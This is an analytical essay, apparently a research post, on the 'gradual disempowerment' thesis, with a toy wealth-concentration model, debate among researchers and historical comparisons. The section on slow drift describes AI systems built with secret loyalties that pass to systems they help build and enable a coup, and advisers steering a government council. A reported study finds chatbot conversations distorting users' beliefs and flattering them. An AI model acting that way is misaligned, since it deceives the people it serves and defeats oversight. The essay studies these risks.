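Someone who controlled automated forces could end popular control of a government in a day. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could also lose control slowly, without a coup and without anyone trying to take power. *Gradual Disempowerment* builds this argument from six claims:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well today, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
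2. People keep them that way partly through deliberate choices, such as voting and buying, and partly because these systems can't run without human work and thought.
3. If AI replaces that work and thought, people lose much of their ability to steer these systems, which may then drift away from what people want.
4. Some of these systems already reward things that harm people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
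5. Failures spread from one system to another. For example, companies can use economic power to change laws, and the new laws can give them more economic power.
6. If all the systems drift at once, people end up unable to command resources or affect what happens, and eventually perhaps unable to keep themselves alive.

Wealth matters to this argument mainly because economic power and law shape each other. People who worry about AI's owners rely on the same loop, but they expect it to leave a few people in charge, while in *Gradual Disempowerment* the owners lose power too. Suppose two companies compete, and one owner insists on understanding every important decision while the other lets AI decide. If the second company grows faster, the first owner must give up control or fall behind. Both may keep their shares and collect dividends, but neither would really be running a company.

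Wealth and law could reinforce each other without owners handing control to AI, and people could hand control to AI even in a society where wealth was equal, so evidence for one doesn't support the other.

### How far the loop between wealth and policy can go

A loop can reinforce itself and still come to a stop. A simple model illustrates this, though its numbers are invented and it is not a forecast. Let s be the share of a country's wealth that AI's owners hold. Each year it changes by

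a × s × (1 − s) − r × (1 − k × s) × s

The first part is what owners gain because their wealth grows faster than other people's. Its strength is a, and it includes (1 − s) because owners can increase their share only while other people hold some wealth. The second part is what owners lose through redistribution, which has strength r when their wealth buys no influence. The number k measures how much their wealth weakens redistribution. If k is 0, their wealth doesn't weaken it at all. If k is 1, redistribution weakens as the owners' share grows and disappears only when they own everything.

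The owners' share stops changing when the two parts are equal, which happens at

s = (a − r) / (a − k × r)

With r at 0.03, the long-run shares are:

| How far wealth weakens redistribution (k) | Owners' share if a = 0.06 | Owners' share if a = 0.12 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 86% |
| 0.8 | 83% | 94% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |

Any influence increases the share of wealth that owners end up with, but that share settles below 100 percent unless k reaches 1. Owners' gains shrink as they run out of other people's wealth to acquire, while some redistribution always remains if k is below 1. With k at 0.8, a fifth of redistribution remains even when owners hold nearly everything, which is eventually enough to cancel their gains. When k is 1, gains and redistribution shrink together. If a is also 0.06, owners' gains stay twice as large as redistribution as their share rises toward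 100 percent.

AI could matter more by raising a than by raising k. Even if wealth buys no influence (k = 0), doubling a raises the long-run share from 50 to 75 percent, a larger increase than raising k from 0 to 0.5 would produce.

The runaway case would also take decades. If owners start with a third of all wealth and k is 1, they need about 96 years to reach 90 percent when a is 0.06, and about 32 years when a is 0.12. Voters would have many elections in which to change course, if elections still decided policy.

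Owners could also use their influence to make their wealth grow faster, for example by weakening competition law. Suppose a rises with the owners' share, from 0.06 when they own nothing to 0.12 when they own everything. With k at 0.5, their long-run share is then 84 percent instead of 67 percent. The share still levels off, because owners who hold nearly everything have almost nothing left to gain, however large a is.

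When k is 0, the model is the same as one that Boghosian, Devitt-Lee and Wang (2016), in *The Growth of Oligarchy in a Yard-Sale Model of Asset Exchange*, derive from a theory of trade. In each trade, two people gamble a fraction of the poorer one's wealth. Even if both are equally likely to win, one person eventually ends up with everything unless there is some redistribution, because the richer person always risks a smaller part of their fortune. Boghosian and colleagues then give the richer person better odds, which improve as the gap in wealth widens. Once this advantage exceeds redistribution, a single oligarch accumulates a share of

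1 − r/a

and stops there. *Oligarchy as a Phase Transition* (2015), an earlier paper on the same model, identified the critical point at which this concentration begins. In a previous version, the richer person had the same extra advantage whether the gap was large or small, and one person ended up with everything. How an advantage grows with wealth can therefore decide whether concentration is partial or total. The advantage in these models concerns trade, however, so they give no evidence about how much political influence wealth buys.

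Nobody has measured k. Elkjær and Iversen found that the rich did not pay a smaller share of their income as they grew richer, which suggests that k has been low for taxes and benefits. But their data include no country where a few owners held most of the wealth. Wossnig assumes that governments can impose and collect the taxes in the simulation, and does not model owners' lobbying or threats to withdraw.

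Redistribution in this model also has to change who owns assets, which a basic income mostly does not do. Growiec and colleagues find that, of the policies they compare, only universal basic capital directly changes the distribution of assets as well as income.

### When a temporary boom has permanent effects

The model assumes that influence grows smoothly with wealth. If influence instead jumps at some point, for example when owners can buy most of the news media, the same economy can settle at either of two very different levels.

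Suppose redistribution has a strength of 0.03 while owners hold less than 60 percent of wealth and 0.01 once they hold more. With *a* at 0.06, the owners' share settles at 50 percent in a country that starts below the threshold and at 83 percent in one that starts above it. Now suppose an AI boom doubles *a* for eight years in a country where the share is 50 percent. The share passes 60 percent just before the boom ends. When *a* returns to 0.06, the share keeps rising towards 83 percent because redistribution has weakened.

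Owners' share would fall much more slowly than it rose. If voters restored redistribution to 0.03 after the share had reached 83 percent, they would have to keep it at that level for about 29 years to bring the share back below 60 percent. Losing one election during that time could undo their progress.

*Unequal Societies* (Bénabou 2000) tries to explain why countries with similar economies and political systems, such as the United States and those of Western Europe, can have such different welfare states. Some redistribution makes most people better off when they can't easily borrow or insure themselves, but support for it tends to fall as inequality rises. Less redistribution then makes inequality last longer, because poor people can't borrow to invest in their own future. One country can therefore remain stuck with high inequality and low redistribution, while a similar country has low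 inequality and high redistribution. The working-paper version (Bénabou 1996) points out that a temporary shock to incomes or to the political system can then have permanent effects.

"Permanent" here means that the economy won't return by itself, though a large enough political change could still move it back. Nobody knows whether the real world has a threshold like this, or where it would be, but if there is one, preventing owners' share from crossing it is much easier than reversing the change later.

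### Would the owners lose power too?

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson accepts that most people could lose power through the processes Kulveit and colleagues describe, but doubts that everyone would. If machines did all the work, wages would disappear, but people who owned capital would still receive the income from it. If AI systems earned wages, competition from new copies could push those wages down to the cost of running the systems, and governments could tax whatever was left. The likely result is that wealth becomes extremely concentrated in the hands of some people, while humans as a group remain in control.

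Davidson makes a similar argument about governments. A few dozen people lead the most powerful countries and AI companies. If they had solved alignment, the problem of making AI reliably do what people want, they could ask truthful AI advisers where their competition was heading. They would then have a strong reason to stop before they lost everything. Davidson guesses that a future in which all humans lose power despite solved alignment is ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. The notes are explicitly rough and give no calculation for this figure.

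Jan Kulveit replied that an institution's AI would serve the institution, and not necessarily the person nominally in charge. Britain's tax authority is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the king has almost no say in what it collects or how the government spends it. Another commenter objected that English kings had resisted losing their powers. Charles I fought Parliament and was executed, and James II was deposed. On this reading, rulers notice when they are losing power and fight to keep it.

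In both cases, much depends on whether anyone has enough control to intervene. A founder with a majority of a company's votes can order changes to its AI. A company with a million small shareholders may have nobody who can, and its managers may rely entirely on its AI for information. Ownership by a public fund or millions of small shareholders would make domination by a few people less likely, but these owners might be worse than a single founder at noticing that the company's AI no longer served them.

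A co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* added that powerful people might knowingly lose control. Someone could accept a deal that made them rich and powerful for a hundred years and then let AI act without human control. Anyone who refused might fall behind those who accepted. Rivals who wanted to stop could also fail to agree on how to share the benefits of stopping.

Competition among dozens of owners therefore makes it hard for any one of them to dominate everyone else, but it also gives each a reason to delegate decisions to faster systems. If only three or four remain, they can more easily agree to slow down, but they can also agree on policies that benefit them at everyone else's expense.

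Davidson and Kulveit also mean different things by alignment. Kulveit believes the argument still works if AI does what its developer wants and settles conflicts between the developer's wishes reasonably well, and would fail only if AI pursued something much more ambitious, such as what humanity would want after careful reflection. In a March 2026 working draft, *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues similarly expect the danger from concentrated power to persist however well developers align their models. They say the danger arises because AI weakens people's leverage in several areas at once by replacing their work, judgement and political participation, and that it could begin well before AI replaced everyone.

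Davidson rejects the claim that owners will lose power, but the criticism supports the claim that everyone else might. The LessWrong essay *Extreme power concentration* warns that the resulting states could be more stable and more totalitarian than any in the past.

Davidson suggests using broad ownership to prevent this. Governments would give everyone money from taxes on AI, require them to invest it, and let them spend only the returns. Kulveit objected that the state would still have to enforce their property rights, so people would depend on it more than they do now. Davidson asked why they would depend on it more, since property already depends completely on the state. Another reply answered this well: a worker who loses their savings can still earn a living, but a pensioner who loses their pension may starve. If AI ended paid work, nearly everyone would be in the pensioner's position.

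Davidson also wondered why economies, cultures and governments would weaken one another when they could just as well strengthen one another. Citizens with money can support a free press, which can help them defend their money. This kind of mutual support also gives Bénabou's theory two stable outcomes. A society that enters the AI boom with widely shared wealth and responsive politicians may be able to keep both, while one that starts with neither lacks this protection.

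### Rivals and rebels

The 80,000 Hours profile of extreme power concentration notes, as a reason for some hope, that almost everyone, including most people who are powerful today, would lose if a small group gained control. A billionaire who owns factories or newspapers has good reason to stop an AI company from becoming stronger than the government. But a rival who prevents one owner's takeover has only defended their own position and may not want to share power with voters, so rivalry helps the public most when the rivals need public support to win.

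Voters may also resist without any help from the rich. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises gradual scenarios for including only feedback that makes the danger grow. In real societies, people interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back. English textile workers known as Luddites broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. Jedlička sees early signs of similar resistance today in hunger strikes and the Hollywood writers' strike over the use of AI. Professionals threatened by AI may also be better at organising than the workers displaced by earlier machines.

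Jedlička expects two hostile camps to form, one made up of owners, AI companies' employees and everyone else whose living depends on AI, and the other of people who have lost their jobs or their independence. The winner could differ between countries. The European Union might absorb the shock through its welfare states and labour laws, while China's Communist Party could control both the technology and how people talk about it.

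This is a strong objection to the idea that people would gradually become powerless without noticing or objecting, but it is weaker evidence that they would win. The Luddites lost, and Jedlička acknowledges that the direct effects of these revolts were often short-lived. In the illustration, backlash would raise r, but it could also raise k by persuading owners to spend more on weakening redistribution.

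Owners could also turn to force. *AI Behavioral Science* (2025) describes a model by the economist Daron Acemoglu and colleagues in which a society can respond to automation by redistributing income, regulating the technology or repressing people. In their model, automation and repression are complements, meaning more of one makes the other more worthwhile. If that is right, governments could have the strongest reason to suppress a backlash in the countries that automate fastest.

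### Would people notice in time?

Davidson argues that gradual disempowerment is less urgent than a coup because people can respond to problems as they appear, whereas resisting a coup may be hopeless by the time it is obvious. If people lost influence slowly, they would have years to study what was going wrong, and better AI to help them fix it.

It is uncertain how many years disempowerment would take. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, points out that the process is gradual only in comparison with a sudden AI takeover. Waiting could also leave people without the means to respond. Irwin and colleagues want governments to pass taxes on AI in advance, because a government that no longer needed its citizens would have less reason to pass them. Their comparison with oil states is doubtful, but their point about timing doesn't depend on it.

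People would also have to detect the loss in time to respond. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that small decreases in human control might go undetected until people had already ceded authority, and notes that no formal framework yet clearly defines gradual disempowerment. Researchers have begun to measure parts of it.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgement with the chatbot's, or lead the user to act against their own values. In some conversations, people asked for the exact words to send to a romantic partner and apparently sent them unchanged. A few later regretted it, and one wrote "it wasn't me". The most common severe problem, distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer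 than one in a thousand conversations.

Moderate and severe cases together seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025. That trend comes from conversations where users chose to give feedback, so a change in who gave feedback could explain it. Users also approved of the worrying conversations more often than they approved of others. Davidson's argument relies on powerful people having truthful AI advisers, but if people prefer advisers that flatter them, companies have a reason to sell those instead.

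But Sharma and colleagues measured effects on individuals, not citizens' collective influence. By their definition, even prisoners can be empowered if they understand their situation and act on their own values. A population could therefore score well while having no effect on policy.

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) defines disempowerment for one person who relies on an AI adviser:

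disempowerment = what the person could have achieved alone − what they can now expect to achieve

The paper judges both amounts by the goals the person started with. If someone could have earned $50,000 a year using their own judgement and, after years of taking advice, can expect only $40,000, the loss is $10,000. With a good adviser, the loss would be negative. The paper leaves out advisers that change what a person wants. This omission is serious in politics, because owners could use AI to persuade people to want the policies that suit owners.

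*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* proposes a scale for society as a whole, from 0 for no meaningful human influence to 1 for strong influence. The scale does not measure how people share that influence, so a country where ten owners decided everything could score close to 1 even though nearly everyone else was powerless.

The most useful measure of whether AI's owners are disempowering everyone else would be whether policy changes when ordinary people change their minds and the owners don't. Researchers can't yet estimate this reliably even when comparing middle-income and affluent Americans. Ordinary people's influence could therefore decline slowly for a long time before statistics showed it, and people might have to rely on cruder signs, such as popular bills that repeatedly fail or elections that change nothing.

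### How Americans reversed concentrated wealth before

The United States has already had a period when a few people owned enormous new industries and had great influence over government. In 1895 the Supreme Court struck down a federal income tax. State legislatures still chose US senators, which made it easier for rich people to buy a seat. In 1899 the copper magnate William Clark bribed Montana legislators to elect him.

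During the Progressive Era, from about the 1890s to the First World War, reformers undid much of this. The government broke up Standard Oil in 1911. In 1913 the states ratified constitutional amendments allowing a federal income tax and the direct election of senators. The Senate had to approve the change to its own elections, and it did so after many states had already found ways to let voters choose their senators.

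The federal income tax returned 18 years after the court's decision. California's Proposition 42 can likewise delay state taxes on AI fortunes without making them impossible. But the new federal tax had a top rate of only 7 percent at first. It became heavy only when the country entered the First World War, which fits Scheve and Stasavage's argument that mass mobilisation did more than votes to raise taxes on the rich.

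The New Deal, President Franklin Roosevelt's reforms of the 1930s, went further by creating Social Security and protecting workers' right to form unions. Strikes then helped workers turn that right into power. In the winter of 1936–37, workers occupied General Motors factories in Flint, Michigan, for 44 days. Police attacked with tear gas, but the strikers drove them off. Governor Frank Murphy sent the National Guard to keep order but refused to use it to remove the strikers. General Motors, one of the largest companies in the world, then recognised their union.

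AI would remove some of what made these victories possible. Workers can't stop an automated factory by refusing to work in it, and automated police might have cleared the Flint factories before the governor had to make any decision. Citizens would no longer have a claim to compensation from the rich for serving in a mass army.

Other conditions could survive. Voters elected Murphy, and automation would make an elected governor's orders matter more, as long as the machines carried them out. Progressive reformers also had allies among farmers and small businesses, who resented the prices that railways and other large companies charged them. Businesses that depend on a few AI suppliers could have the same complaint. Journalists helped too, as when Ida Tarbell's history of Standard Oil reached a wide public through a popular magazine. A modern equivalent would need readers who could still find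 and trust it.

The New Deal also followed an economic disaster that discredited business leaders and wiped out many fortunes. An AI economy might never have such a crisis. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Rose Hadshar describes a future in which elections continue and the candidate who promises the most generous material benefits wins. A small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and investment and shapes what everyone believes, and people accept this because they are getting richer. Such voters would be relatively disempowered but would have far less reason to revolt than the unemployed had in 1932.

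These two periods are a small sample, both from a country that remained a democracy. They are good evidence that voters can reverse concentrated wealth while elections work and the economy needs their labor. They don't show whether elections would be enough if the economy didn't need that labor, though the income tax and Senate amendments depended less directly on strikes than union recognition did. If AI gradually weakens workers' bargaining power, reformers are most likely to succeed while workers can still use strikes as well as votes.

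### How slow drift could ease a seizure of power

Experts disagree about whether to worry more about people who deliberately seize power or about economic forces that concentrate it without anyone planning it. Hadshar writes in *New 80k problem profile* that she wishes the relative importance of the two were better understood. Laws and security measures can directly target deliberate seizure because it involves particular people breaking or bending the rules, whereas every step in a gradual concentration of power may be legal and even popular.

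A gradual increase in owners' influence can make a deliberate seizure of power easier. 80,000 Hours notes that as wealth becomes more concentrated, the richest people can more easily gain political influence and put themselves in a position to seize power. Its profile illustrates this with an invented company, Apex AI, which supplies the security systems, data analysis and AI advisers for a government council that oversees AI. When the president proposes blocking a merger that would make Apex even larger, economic models from the council's AI predict collapse, and the proposal fails. By 2035 Apex's executives could take over the council openly, but they don't need to, because its AI already steers every major decision in their favor.

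A company in Apex's position might also build secret loyalties into its AI. The systems would appear to work normally while serving a few people, and could pass that loyalty on to systems they helped build. If the army later used those systems, the company's leaders could stage a coup without persuading any soldiers. A company with no government contracts would find this much harder.

The wealth model leaves out the danger that somebody seizes power. A country could stay for decades at a point where owners held 83 percent of wealth and voters still had some influence. But suppose the chance of somebody seizing power is 0.1 percent a year in a fairly equal society and 1 percent a year in this one. Over 30 years, the total chance is about 3 percent in the first case and 26 percent in the second. The annual probabilities are invented, but they show how inequality can be dangerous even if it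 doesn't get worse.

A seizure of power would also be harder to reverse than the gradual growth in influence before it. 80,000 Hours gives three reasons. People could no longer resist by withholding their work or military service. An AI-run government could preserve a dictator's aims indefinitely after the dictator died. And if one country or company dominated the world, no foreign rival could threaten it.

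The last reason applies only if a single power wins everywhere. Until then, other countries could shelter opponents, preserve free institutions and compete with the regime. Jedlička's expectation that countries will take different paths is therefore a good reason to doubt Kulveit and colleagues' fear that disempowerment would be global and permanent. Those differences would offer less protection to people inside the country where power had been seized, especially if that country also had the strongest AI.
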